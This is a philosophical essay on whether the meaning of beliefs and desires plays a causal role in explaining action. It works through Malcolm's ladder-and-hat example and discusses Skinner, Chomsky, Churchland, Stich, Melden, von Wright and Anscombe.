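# Must meaning figure in causal explanations of what agents do?

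## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

People usually explain what someone did by citing what that person wanted and believed. Physiologists explain the same behaviour by nerves and muscles, without mentioning wants or beliefs. How the two kinds of explanation fit together is an old problem in the philosophy of mind and action. Part of the problem concerns meaning. A belief is about something, and it is presumably also a physical condition of a brain. Does what it is about make any difference to what the believer does?

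*The Conceivability of Mechanism* (Malcolm, 1968) contains an example simple enough to use throughout this discussion. The wind blows a man's hat onto a roof. He wants it back, and he climbs a ladder to get it.

Suppose a man climbs a ladder, and we ask why. A physiologist could answer that his motor neurons released neurotransmitters at his muscles, the muscle fibres contracted, and his limbs moved up the rungs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the same kind of account of a woman eating a peach. A neighbour would answer that the man wanted his hat and believed he needed a ladder to reach it. Both answers look true. The physiologist's account can include the hat, as an object that reflected light into the man's eyes, but it cannot include his wanting the hat, or at least not under that name.

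### Prediction, explanation and causation

Discussions of cases like this often fail to distinguish three questions: whether predicting that the man will climb requires knowing what his inner states mean, whether explaining why he climbed requires knowing this, and whether the meaning itself helped cause the climb.

Prediction is the easiest to separate from the rest. A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining or causing it. Intentions can likewise predict an action without explaining it. Knowing whether the man intends to climb helps predict whether he will, but as Malcolm points out, "he intended to climb it" usually does little to explain why he did, whereas "he wanted his hat" does explain it. There are exceptions. If a man climbs a flagpole as soon as he leaves prison, learning that he decided to do it before he was locked up helps explain why he did. How much prediction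 needs meanings also depends on who is predicting. The neighbour has little else to go on, but Malcolm imagines a neurologist who forecasts people's movements from their brain states alone, and does so better than anyone who relies on their purposes.

Explanation and causation are harder to distinguish, partly because of the word "cause". In ordinary English, someone can ask "What caused you to climb the ladder?" and be told "I wanted to get my hat". Malcolm at one point uses "cause" for anything that even partly explains a piece of behaviour, and in that sense nobody could deny that reasons are causes. The dispute needs a narrower sense, in which a *causal explanation* cites something that helped to produce the event. Many explanations are not causal in this sense, such as when the rules of chess explain why moving a rook diagonally is illegal. An *explanation by reasons* explains an action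 by the agent's beliefs, desires, intentions or purposes, and philosophers disagree about whether it resembles a physiologist's causal explanation or the explanation from the rules of chess.

Even if the man's belief about his hat did help to cause the climb, the question about meaning is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* describes the remaining difficulty as explaining how something mental could cause what it does *as* mental. The belief might have moved the man's legs purely through its electrical and chemical properties, with what it was about contributing nothing.

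### Movements, actions and what states mean

An *event* is anything that happens at a particular time and place, such as the gust, the hat's landing on the tiles, or the climb. A *bodily movement*, such as the rising of a foot, is also an event, and it can happen to someone who does nothing, as when a nurse lifts an unconscious patient's foot. An *action* is something a person does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* credits the American philosopher Donald Davidson with the widely held view that an action is something a person does intentionally under at least one description.

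In Davidson's example, someone flips a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a burglar. On his account the person has acted once, and that act is intentional under the description "flipping the switch" but not under the description "alerting the burglar". Likewise, the man on the ladder puts his weight on the third rung, goes after his hat and frightens a pigeon in a single act, though he means to do only some of these things. Other philosophers count several actions here, and the count affects whether different explanations can conflict. If the rising of the foot and the going after the hat are one event, the physiologist and the neighbour are explaining the same thing, and their explanations may conflict. If they are two events, perhaps each explanation concerns a different event and there is no conflict.

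The *content*, or meaning, of a mental state is what it represents, in this case that the hat is on the roof. The *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, such as a pattern of neural firing. Suppose the man's wife leaves him a note that reads "your hat is on the roof". If he folds it up to wedge a door, the thickness of the paper holds the door in place and the message is irrelevant. If he reads it and fetches the ladder, the message seems to matter. But a sceptic can reply that only the shapes of the letters reached his eyes, and that the same shapes acting on the same nervous system would have sent him to the ladder whatever they meant. The same doubt applies to the belief in his head, whose vehicle acts on other neurons by its physical properties.

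One way to test a causal claim is to ask a *counterfactual* question, which is about what would have happened if something had been different. Malcolm holds that part of what it means to say one event caused another is that the second would not have occurred without the first. If the man had not wanted his hat, he would presumably have stayed on the ground. The test is imperfect, because if he had also been planning to clear the gutters, he might have climbed up even without wanting the hat, yet wanting the hat could still have been what caused him to climb.

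A more active test is an *intervention*, which sets one variable of a system from outside, leaving the rest of its workings alone, to see what changes. Malcolm imagines an extreme version, in which a technician controls a boy's limbs by altering the states of his nervous system at will. A milder version would be to shout to the man that the hat has blown down again. If he stops climbing, a change in his belief seems to have made the difference, but the shout also changed his brain.

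The mental *supervenes* on the physical if there can be no mental difference without some physical difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a dot-matrix picture of the Mona Lisa, which nobody can change without changing the dots. The dependence runs one way, so two men can share the belief that a hat is on a roof while their neurons differ. *Philosophical Naturalism* (Papineau 1993) adds the qualification that some properties of a thing also depend on its surroundings, as a lump's weight depends on the gravity around it. Philosophers have described pairs of people with physically identical brains whose thoughts are about different things. A physicalist who accepts these cases has to let the content of a thought depend on the person's surroundings as well as on the brain.

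### Physical completeness, determinism and mechanism

Much of the doubt about whether reasons cause actions comes from *physical completeness*, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau's version allows for chance by saying that earlier physical events, together with physical laws, determine either each physical event or its probability. We therefore never have to look outside physics for a sufficient cause of the man's foot rising. Psychology is not complete in this way, because mental events can have causes that are not mental. Papineau's example is the pain of sitting on a drawing pin.

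Completeness alone does not imply that the man's wanting his hat did nothing. That conclusion needs a further premise, because completeness provides one sufficient cause but leaves open whether there are others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the name "closure" for the stronger claim that physical events have *only* physical causes, and reports that most philosophers in the debate do not endorse it.

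The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines *determinism* as the thesis that the way things are at one time, given the laws of nature, fixes the way things go afterwards. This concerns the state of the whole world. The gust alone did not fix what followed, since a ringing phone might have called the man indoors. *What is Determinism* objects to a similar definition, now standard in writing on free will, on which the facts at one time plus the laws *entail* every later truth. It calls for a definition that explicitly mentions natural necessity, but this dispute does not affect the ladder example.

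Determinism also differs from predictability. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow into large ones, so even if the laws fix everything, perhaps no finite creature inside the world can work out what comes next. And the neighbour can safely predict the climb whether or not determinism is true.

Completeness and determinism can each hold without the other, though people often treat them as a single threat to reasons. Suppose completeness holds, but a quantum event in one of the man's synapses leaves it open whether his foot will rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007) points out that prior physical circumstances may still fix the *chance* that it rises. A desire that acted as a separate force would have to change that chance, and completeness rules this out even if determinism is false.

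The same entry describes a period when many scientists believed in something like determinism without completeness. When physicists accepted the conservation of energy in the mid-nineteenth century, they did not rule out special mental forces, but required them to obey strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might have added energy to the world. Many people in the late nineteenth century thought that the mind stored "nervous energy" and released it as movement. In a world like that, the state of everything on Monday, including mental forces, could fix the climb on Tuesday, and still no purely physical cause would be enough to lift the man's foot. Scientific opinion later turned towards completeness because detailed work on the body, especially on nerve cells, found no physical effects that called for forces unknown outside living things.

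*Mechanism* is Malcolm's name for a more specific thesis, that a neurophysiological theory can explain and predict every movement of a human body except those that outside forces produce. The laws of this imagined theory all have the form "whenever an organism of structure S is in neural state q, it makes movement m", and none refers to purposes. Malcolm calls mechanism a special application of determinism. It could be false even in a physically complete world, for instance if chance events in synapses meant that the same neural state led to different movements at different times. Malcolm argued that if mechanism is true, the man's wish for his hat had nothing to do with his going up the ladder.

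### Where the question comes from

The complaint that a bodily explanation leaves out the real cause goes back at least to Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates, in prison awaiting execution, recalls eagerly reading Anaxagoras, who said that mind orders all things but then explained them by air, ether and water. Socrates compares this to saying that he does everything with his mind, and then explaining why he is sitting in prison by his bones, joints and sinews. He says the true causes are that the Athenians voted to condemn him and that he thinks it more just to stay and accept the penalty. If he had not thought so, his bones and sinews would long ago have been in Megara or Boeotia, carried there by an opinion about what was best. He grants that he could not act without them, but he distinguishes a cause from the conditions it needs in order to be a cause.

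The remark about Megara is a counterfactual argument that works well against Anaxagoras. Bones and sinews serve equally for staying and for running away, so they cannot explain why Socrates did one rather than the other. The argument works less well against a modern neurophysiologist. If the mental supervenes on the physical, a Socrates who had judged it best to run would have had a different brain, and that difference could explain why his legs took him to Megara. The passage also describes an opinion as carrying a body somewhere. Socrates seems to think that his reasons move him, though the Greek word *aitia*, which translators render as "cause", is closely related to the word for being responsible for something.

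In the nineteenth century the dispute became about whole sciences. The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) held that the natural sciences look for causal explanations by laws, while the human sciences, in which he included history, economics and the study of literature, aim above all to understand what people's actions mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008), he argued in an 1894 essay that explaining is purely intellectual, while understanding draws on all the powers of the mind. Later readers sometimes draw the line more sharply than Dilthey, who accepted that there could be causal laws of economic growth or scientific progress and denied only that there could be laws of history as a whole. By 1900 he was arguing that people come to understand even themselves by interpreting what they have said and done, rather than by introspection.

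Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher of science, rejected any such division of labour. In his 1942 essay on general laws in history, quoted at length in *Hempel after 70 years* (2012), he argued that all explanations must have the same form. An explanation must combine statements that certain events occurred with universal hypotheses. Evidence must support both, and together they must logically imply that the event in question took place. Philosophers call this the *covering-law model*. Hempel knew that historians hardly ever write this way, and he concluded that most of what they offer is an "explanation sketch", with gaps where the laws should go. He thought that imagining oneself in another person's position might suggest a hypothesis but did not explain anything.

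By that standard, "he wanted his hat" is also a sketch. The missing law would have to be something like "anyone who wants a hat back, and believes that this takes a ladder, climbs one". That is false, because some people are afraid of heights, or cannot find a ladder, or suspect that someone will take it away while they are up there. One can add "provided nothing gets in the way", but nobody can list everything that might. *Hempel after 70 years* concludes that the social sciences have never found laws as strong as Hempel required, only generalisations that hold of some people some of the time, and that explanation should look instead for mechanisms, in the ordinary sense of recurring processes rather than Malcolm's sense. This counts heavily against Hempel's model of history, but less against the view that reasons are causes, because everyday physical causes have the same problem. The Stanford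 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on determinism notes that almost any set of events one calls sufficient for an effect is sufficient only if nothing disrupts it.

### Four answers

There are four views about the man on the ladder. The first is that the physical causes are enough: once the nerves and muscles are accounted for, the meaning of his brain states adds no further cause of the climb. The second is that his reasons explain the climb by showing its point, without having helped to cause it. The third, *causalism*, is that wanting the hat explains the climb only because it helped to cause it. Davidson is its best-known defender, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the broad idea that explanations by reasons are somehow causal as the dominant position. The fourth is that some regularities in behaviour are visible only in terms of meaning. People who want their hats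 back will use a ladder or a rake, or ring a neighbour with a longer ladder, and nothing in the physics of their movements identifies these as the same sort of action. Some of these views can be combined, and many causalists also accept the fourth.

Artificial neural networks raise the question again. Part of the difficulty with brains has always been that nobody can see most of what goes on inside them, but the engineers who run a language model can record every number it computes, change any of them, and run the model again. They can observe all the vehicles and intervene on them as freely as the technician Malcolm imagined. People still disagree about what the numbers mean and whether their meaning, if they have any, helps explain what the system does.

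## The view that physical causes are enough

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner and the philosophers Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich each worked out what psychology would look like if psychologists accepted that physical causes are enough to explain why the man climbs the ladder. None of them thought that a science of behaviour has to mention what anyone's inner states are about. Skinner looked for the causes of behaviour outside the body, in a person's surroundings and past. Churchland expected neuroscientists to find them in the brain. Stich wanted psychologists to go on talking about inner states, but to classify them much as a programmer classifies the symbols in a computer.

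### Skinner's behaviourism

Skinner's main example in *Why Organisms Behave*, a chapter of his 1953 book *Science and Human Behavior*, is a man who is brought into a room and has a glass of water put in front of him. The experimenter can make him more likely to drink it by depriving him of water beforehand, heating the room until he sweats, or salting his food, and can make him very unlikely to drink it by getting him to drink a lot first. Most people would say these procedures work by changing how thirsty he is.

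Skinner describes a chain with three links: something an experimenter does to a person from outside, an inner condition such as thirst, and behaviour such as drinking. If the first reliably produces the second, and the second the third, then the first reliably produces the third, and a psychologist can study that relation without mentioning thirst. Anyone who wants to make the person drink has to start with the first link anyway, because the instruction "make him thirsty" is no use without an explanation of how. Skinner said inner states were "not relevant in a functional analysis", meaning an account that relates behaviour to outside conditions a scientist can observe and change. His argument did not depend on denying that inner states exist.

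Skinner also thought that explanations by inner states were often circular. We see a man drink, conclude that he is thirsty, and then explain the drinking by the thirst. When a professor turns up in the wrong classroom, people say that his mind was absent, but their only evidence is that he turned up there. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, Skinner went further and claimed that an inner cause explains nothing until someone has explained that cause (quoted in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2019). This asks too much, because a gust of wind can explain how a hat came to be on a roof even if nobody can explain the gust.

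The charge of circularity is better, but it applies only where the behaviour is the sole evidence for the inner state. Suppose that deprivation, heat and salt all work through a single state. A psychologist who finds that a new drug makes rats drink more can then predict that they will also work harder for water, so the inner state is useful and the reasoning is not circular. Skinner also relied on the fact that nobody in 1953 could alter the relevant neural processes directly. Neuroscientists can now switch chosen neurons on and off in living animals. Skinner had said that such a technique would add to our control of behaviour, but that we would still need to study outside conditions.

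Skinner treated meaning in the same way. In *A Psychological Analysis of Verbal Behavior*, notes from a course he taught in 1947, he called words and their meanings the last stronghold of mentalistic hypotheses about behaviour. He set out his case at length in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). People say that a speaker chose certain words because of the idea or meaning she wanted to express, but when asked for evidence of the idea, they offer a paraphrase, which is only more words. He also could not identify anything that the meaning could be. Saying "Doe" does not convey the man himself to anyone, even if only one man has that name, and no object corresponds to "nevertheless".

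Skinner replaced meaning with a history of *reinforcement*. An event reinforces the behaviour it follows if it makes that behaviour more likely in future, as when a rat presses a bar, gets food, and then presses the bar more often. Skinner treats "fast" meaning quick and "fast" meaning firmly fixed as two units of behaviour that happen to sound alike. The conditions that also produce "speedy" control the first, and conditions like those that produce "fixed" control the second. For Skinner, the man goes up the ladder because his past efforts to recover things from high places were reinforced, and because the hat on the roof resembles the situations in which they were. Skinner requires a scientist to describe these causes in physical terms, without the shortcut of asking what the sight of the hat means to the man.

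It is doubtful that anyone can explain in purely physical terms even whether a man will drink a glass of water. Skinner notices that the man might "suspect" poison, or refuse to drink just to prove that nobody can predict what he will do. He replies that these cases only remind us of further variables in the man's history with water and with people like the experimenter. That may be so, but the histories that could make a person suspicious include reading a detective story, overhearing a whisper and having had a cruel brother, and these have little in common physically. They seem to be alike in that each could give someone the idea that something is wrong with the water.

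### Chomsky's painting and Hebb's numbers

The linguist Noam Chomsky raised this kind of difficulty in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). Skinner had claimed that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to extremely subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky points out that the person might instead have said that it clashed with the wallpaper, that it was tilted or hanging too low, that it was hideous, or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" For each remark, Skinner would have to say that a different property of the painting controlled it.

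Once someone has spoken, it is easy to name a suitable property. If she says "tilted", we can say the tilt controlled her response. But the painting was tilted, Dutch and too low all along, and the same light would have reached her eyes whichever remark she was about to make. One property counts as the stimulus because she noticed it, or because she took the painting to be an example of a Dutch school rather than a badly hung object. The "stimulus" therefore depends partly on what the painting was to her, which Skinner had said a scientist must not guess at. In Chomsky's phrase, stimuli are "driven back into the organism". They also become useless for prediction, since nobody knows which stimulus is at work until the person responds.

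Names raise a related problem for Skinner, who held that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky replied that he had often used "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by the man or the city. Skinner also spoke of "remote" control when an envoy comes home and reports on what he saw abroad. Chomsky concluded that "control" in such passages is just a misleading paraphrase of "refer to".

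A behaviourist could reply that the speaker's history determines which property controls the response. A student leaving an art history lecture will probably say "Dutch", while a picture framer may say "tilted". Chomsky accepts that behaviour is some function of present and past inputs, but regards this as only a statement of the problem. He disputes that the function is simple enough to write down without studying how the organism processes its inputs. So his review shows that Skinner had not managed to explain verbal behaviour without meanings, but leaves open whether someone with a better account of the organism could.

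The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb used a shorter example in his introductory classes in the 1960s, as his student Stevan Harnad recounts in *Cohabitation*. Hebb would present two numbers, such as 7 and 2, and then remind the class how different their response would have been if someone had earlier told them to subtract, add or multiply. The same two stimuli can produce the answer 5, 9 or 14, even if the instruction came much earlier.

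Harnad says that this does not refute a behaviourist, who can treat the instruction as part of the input. The whole sequence "subtract", "7", "2" then produces "5", however long the pause after the first word. Skinner gives similar examples in *Verbal Behavior*, where he notes that "four" prompts "five" in someone who is counting, "six" in someone counting by twos, and "one" in someone reciting the digits of pi.

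According to Harnad, Hebb wanted his students to see that something must go on between the instruction and the answer, and that this is what psychologists ought to study. Rote learning might explain how a student who is told to subtract answers 5 when given 7 and 2, but it does not explain how she works out 1,787 from 4,738 and 2,951, a pair of numbers she has almost certainly never met before. She must have retained the instruction in some form and applied a procedure. This is a good case for inner states but not yet for meaning, since a pocket calculator also retains an instruction and applies a procedure, and an engineer can explain how without supposing that the calculator understands subtraction.

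### Churchland's case for eliminating beliefs

Skinner thought beliefs and desires were a distraction. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, suggests that they may not exist. *Eliminative materialism* is the thesis that our common-sense account of the mind is a radically false theory, and that neuroscientists will eventually replace it rather than explain what makes it true. If so, we would abandon explanations such as "he wanted his hat", just as chemists abandoned the eighteenth-century theory that burning involves phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist.

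Churchland begins by arguing that common-sense psychology, or *folk psychology*, is a theory. People use it to explain and predict what others do, which he thinks requires at least rough laws. One of his examples is, roughly, that a person who wants something, believes that a certain step would bring it about, and is able to take that step will take it, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies. The neighbour's explanation applies this law to a hat and a ladder.

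Clauses like the "barring" clause made trouble for Hempel's demand for strict laws, but Churchland points out that the classical gas law has one too, since it fails at very high pressures and densities. He also finds the same structure in both kinds of law. The gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature through arithmetical relations between numbers, and folk psychology relates beliefs and desires through logical relations between propositions, which are the things a person believes or wants to be the case.

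A theory can be false even if everyone believes it, like the old theory that the sphere of the heavens turns daily. So the next step is to assess folk psychology like any other theory. Churchland complains that it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory, or how someone catches a ball on the run. Folk psychology does worst with learning, because if learning consists of storing and manipulating beliefs, it is hard to see how a baby learns to store and manipulate them in the first place.

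Churchland thinks the history of folk psychology also counts against it. People used to explain the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, but now explain only humans and the higher animals this way. He says that even with these, we are hardly better at it than Sophocles was. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience have merged into a single account of what human beings are, with no visible place for beliefs and desires. He concludes that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination, and says explicitly that the evidence so far supports no stronger conclusion.

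The list of failures is not very persuasive. Folk psychology is mainly an account of deliberate action, so leaving sleep unexplained is no more a fault in it than leaving earthquakes unexplained is in a theory of tides. It explains deliberate action well, and Churchland himself calls the average person's success at explaining and predicting behaviour remarkable. The point about learning is better, because it concerns where beliefs come from. The point about isolation from the other sciences is also better.

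Some critics deny that common-sense psychology is an early attempt at a theory of the mind. Bogdan, who had argued the point at length in 1991, holds that it is a social practice of gathering, using and sharing information about other people. Such a practice does not have to explain memory or assume any particular mechanism in the brain. This answers much of the challenge from neuroscience, but maybe not all of it, because the neighbour who says that the man climbed because he wanted his hat is still making a claim about why he climbed, which could be false.

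Others defend folk psychology on the ground that it is abstract. According to *functionalism*, a state is a belief because of its causal relations to perceptions, behaviour and other inner states, so brains built very differently could all have beliefs. If so, a theory about one kind of brain could not replace talk of beliefs, because it would leave out what the different brains have in common.

Churchland answers with a story about alchemists, who held that a spirit called mercury makes metals shiny and able to melt. When modern chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" was really an abstract functional state, consisting in reflecting light, melting when heated, and so on, and that no theory of atoms could replace it. This defense would have saved a terrible theory. The story shows that an abstract theory can still be false, but it does not establish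 the relevant similarity, that folk psychology does its job as badly as alchemy did.

Folk psychology may also survive as a standard for how people ought to think, even when they don't meet it. Churchland replies that its laws describe only a modest sort of rationality, and that some describe things nobody admires. For example, one law is that people who desperately want something to be true are usually shattered when they learn it is not.

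Many philosophers have thought that eliminative materialism refutes itself. A statement is only a string of noises unless the speaker believes something and intends to communicate it. If eliminative materialism is true, nobody believes or intends anything, so any statement of it is meaningless and cannot be true.

Churchland replies that this argument assumes that beliefs and intentions give words their meaning, and that theory of meaning is part of what he doubts. He borrows a parallel from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, in which a seventeenth-century critic answers someone who denies that living things contain a vital spirit. If the denial were true, the critic says, the speaker would have no vital spirit and would therefore be dead, and a dead man's words are meaningless noise. Nobody today would accept this argument, because it assumes that vital spirit is what makes people alive.

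Churchland's answer works against the quick version of the charge, but he still needs another account of what it is to assert something or to have evidence for it. We now have another account of what it is to be alive, but no neuroscientist has yet supplied one for assertion or evidence. Churchland offers only speculation, and says so. In one of his scenarios, people wear implants that link their brains directly. He notes that the cable between the two halves of a brain can carry more than 200 million bits a second, against fewer than 500 for spoken English, and imagines that people with such a link might give up sentences altogether. That would change how they communicate, but it is not obvious that they would stop wanting things.

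### Stich's syntactic theory

In his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, the American philosopher Stich proposed a less drastic view, the *syntactic theory of mind*. He argued that psychologists should sort inner states by their *syntactic properties* and leave out their contents. A syntactic property is one that a representation has because of its form alone, whatever the representation means. A logic student or a computer, for example, can go from "P and Q" to "P" without knowing what either letter stands for.

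Stich's later essay *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (reprinted in 2011) quotes the book's account of what a psychologist would do. She first specifies a set of abstract formulas. She then proposes that everyone has brain states that help cause behaviour and can be matched to these formulas, though the matching may differ between people. Finally, she states her laws in terms of the formulas. One law might be that a state matching "if P then Q", together with a state matching "P", tends to cause a state matching "Q". In the man with the ladder, "P" might match what most people would call his belief that the hat is on the roof, but the law does not mention hats or roofs.

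Stich agrees with the philosopher Michael Devitt that a brain state has its syntax only because of what causes it and what it causes, so the syntax is not a formula written somewhere in the brain. On the "skinny" standard, two states have the same syntax if they interact in the same way with other inner states. On the "fat" standard, which Stich prefers, their links with stimuli and behaviour must also be much the same.

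Stich's theory keeps much that Skinner and Churchland gave up. It includes inner states that cause behavior, so it can explain what happened in Hebb's students between the instruction "subtract" and the answer "5". The same laws can also apply to people with different brains. Stich claims only that scientists should not appeal to beliefs, not that beliefs do not exist. But within psychology, he can no longer say what a state is about or whether it is true.

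Stich has several arguments for giving this up. One starts from physically identical people whose thoughts are about different things. Another is that ordinary judgments about what someone believes change with the context in which the question comes up. He also argues that sorting mental states by content groups together ones that work differently. Suppose someone trustworthy tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both come to believe it, so their beliefs have the same content. But many sights and sounds would have produced that belief in Stich and not in Keller, so the two states have different causal roles and different fat syntax. Similarly, a good reasoner and a poor one may share a belief and draw different conclusions from it. If the brain works entirely by syntax, laws about content will obscure these differences.

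The American philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that the mind works by syntax but thought that psychology needed content as well. He and others saw the cognitive psychology of the 1970s as an extension of common-sense psychology that also explained behaviour by states with contents. If they were right, folk psychology was not as stagnant as Churchland said. Stich thought they had misread that work and that its explanations were already syntactic. Fodor wrote that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

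Critics of Stich reply that his theory loses generalisations that matter, and the cat example can also support their view. Suppose that neither Stich nor Keller wants a cat in the room. Stich will ask someone to take it out, and Keller will ask by spelling the words into a companion's hand. People who believe there is a cat in the room, and do not want one there, try to have it removed. This generalisation covers both of them, and it would also cover people with other senses and other languages. A psychologist who sorts by fat syntax puts Stich and Keller in different classes, so she needs separate laws for them and cannot explain why those laws lead to the same result. Even "asking for the cat's removal" describes what they do by its meaning, since the movements of a tongue and of a hand have little in common.

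A syntactic theory also has trouble explaining why actions succeed. The man gets his hat back partly because he is right about where it is. A syntactic theory can describe which states he is in and what they will make him do, but not whether any of them is true, so it cannot use their truth to explain why his trip up the ladder succeeds. Stich accepts that talk of content has important uses in ordinary life, but explaining why people's actions tend to succeed seems to be a job for a science of behaviour.

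Stich's own standard is not very exact, either. No two people have states with precisely the same causes and effects, so someone has to decide how similar states must be to count as having the same syntax. That decision may be no less vague than deciding whether two people believe the same thing. Stich also restricts his claims to psychology that treats the mind as a manipulator of symbols. He says neither his account nor Fodor's fits comfortably with *connectionism*, which models the mind as a network of simple connected units.

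### What each view still has to supply

Skinner, Churchland and Stich all hold that a scientist could identify what moves a man's legs when he fetches his hat without knowing what it means. Even if every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, psychologists may not be able to find useful laws of behaviour without referring to content. Each of the three views also depends on a way of describing people that its supporters have yet to produce, even for an action this ordinary.

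A behaviourist would need to predict, in physical terms, which features of a scene a given person will respond to, and to do so outside the artificial conditions of a laboratory. Churchland needs a neuroscience that predicts the climb at least as well as the neighbour does. He also needs to explain how the neighbour is right so often with a radically false theory, just as a chemist can explain why some of the alchemists' recipes worked.

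Stich's task is in some ways the most difficult, because he has to choose how finely to sort inner states. If he sorts them finely, people who see, speak or reason differently will fall under different laws, and those laws will miss what these people have in common when they go to get their hats. He can group them together by sorting more coarsely, but then he has to say what makes their states alike without mentioning that they are all about a hat.

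## The view that reasons explain actions without causing them

Skinner, Churchland and Stich all assumed that the neighbour who says "he wanted his hat" is trying to say what caused the man to climb the ladder, and they thought scientists could do better. In the 1950s and early 1960s many philosophers rejected that assumption. They thought the neighbour was making the climb intelligible, by showing what the man was doing and why it seemed worth doing to him, and that this differs from finding causes. If they were right, a complete physiology of climbing would not compete with the neighbour's explanation, just as an account of how a pianist's fingers move does not compete with an explanation of why the piece ends in a minor key.

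Most of these philosophers had learned from Ludwig Wittgenstein, an Austrian who taught at Cambridge and distrusted the picture of wishes and thoughts as parts of a hidden machine. Several wrote for a series of short monographs that Davidson later called the "small red books". In *One Fell Swoop*, Sandis (2015) finds more disagreement among these books than Davidson allowed, but also a shared suspicion of any philosophy that models the study of people on natural science. Candlish and Damnjanovic (2013) write in *Reasons, actions, and the will* that by 1963 many philosophers were convinced that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

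### The logical connection argument

In *Free Action* (1961), the American philosopher A. I. Melden describes a driver who raises his arm as he nears an intersection. When we learn that he wanted to tell other drivers he was about to turn, we learn that he was signalling. Melden thought that a motive explains an action by giving this fuller description of it, and that it is a confusion to look for an earlier inner event that made the arm go up.

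He supported this with an argument about what causes have to be like, which philosophers call the *logical connection argument*. Cam (1978), in *The Logical Connection Argument*, separates several versions of it. The most familiar goes roughly as follows:

1. A cause and its effect are distinct, so we can conceive of either one occurring without the other.
2. We must therefore be able to identify the cause without mentioning the effect.
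3. We can identify an intention or a desire only by mentioning the act it is an intention or desire to do.
4. An intention or desire is therefore not a cause of that act.

Step 1 comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who held that we can never infer one thing from another just by examining the first closely. Someone could study a spark and have no idea that sparks make petrol vapour explode. Melden thought desires were different, because nobody can say which desire the man with the ladder had without mentioning getting the hat. Cam also finds the argument in *The Explanation of Behaviour*, a 1964 book by the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor. Taylor was attacking behaviourists for leaving out people's purposes and goals, and he also gave the needs and desires of other animals a central place.

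The standard reply is that the argument confuses events with descriptions of them. Suppose a dropped cigarette starts a fire. "The cigarette caused the fire" is informative, and "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is logically true, but both sentences are about the same cigarette. The logical link in the second sentence does not show that the cigarette didn't cause the fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with sunburn. Damaged skin counts as sunburn only if the sun caused the damage, yet the sun and the burn are separate things. Davidson made this reply famous, though Annette Baier had published a similar criticism in 1962.

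So step 2 is true only if it means that *some* description of the cause leaves out the effect. Desires seem to have such descriptions. Cam imagines an act of will that made him raise his bedroom blind, and points out that he could call it "the volition I had at 7.34 this morning". Likewise, we could describe the man's desire as the one that came over him at ten past three, when he looked out of the window. If desires are brain states, a neurologist could supply many more descriptions. A time of day tells us nothing about what the desire was like, as a defender of Melden may complain, but a description can pick out a cause without doing that. For example, "the thing that happened in the kitchen at noon" may pick out the start of a fire.

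Desires also seem to pass Hume's test in step 1. The man could want his hat but stay on the ground because he is afraid of heights, or climb the ladder without wanting the hat.

Even philosophers on Melden's side came to doubt the argument. Frederick Stoutland reviewed its main versions in *The Logical Connection Argument* (1970) and concluded that none showed the causal theory to be inconsistent. He still thought the theory was wrong, because intentions have to be understood in terms of their ends. Sandis also accepts Davidson's criticism of the argument, but thinks that in rejecting it Davidson also discarded a valuable positive account of how reasons bear on actions.

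### Von Wright's practical syllogism

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright thought that Melden was substantially right but had argued badly. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971) he tried to repair the argument with what he called a *practical syllogism*. For the man with the ladder, it would run:

- The man intends to get his hat back.
- He considers that he cannot get it back unless he climbs the ladder.
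- Therefore he sets himself to climb the ladder.

Von Wright added clauses about timing and an exception for someone who forgets or is prevented. He presented the resulting argument as one in which anyone who accepts the premises is logically bound to accept the conclusion. On a causal theory, getting from the premises to the conclusion would also require a law about how such people behave.

Von Wright's main argument is that we cannot verify the statement about the man's intention without the statement about his action, or the reverse. To find out whether he really intends to get his hat back, we have to see whether he sets about getting it. To find out whether his movements on the rungs are an attempt to get the hat rather than an inspection of the gutters, we have to know what he intends. Von Wright concluded that the facts the two statements report are not logically independent, so one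 cannot be the cause of the other. He was using "cause" in a limited sense. Winch explains in *Causality and action* that by "Humean causation" von Wright meant only a relation between logically independent things, without Hume's further view that causation consists in regularity.

Cam replies that we can ordinarily check the two separately, and that even if we couldn't, one could still cause the other. The second point seems right. For most of history, physicians could detect an infection only by its symptoms, yet the infection still caused them. But von Wright was right that we work out what people are doing together with why they are doing it.

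### Anscombe on "Why?" and practical knowledge

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a student of Wittgenstein's, did not rely on the logical connection argument. Her book *Intention* (1957) begins by observing that people ask "Why?" about actions in a special sense, which asks for the agent's reason for acting. Suppose the man on the ladder flinches and says that a clap of thunder startled him. He has given a cause of his flinching but no reason for it. If someone asks why he is frightening the pigeon and he answers that he didn't know he was, he refuses the question, and he is not frightening the pigeon intentionally.

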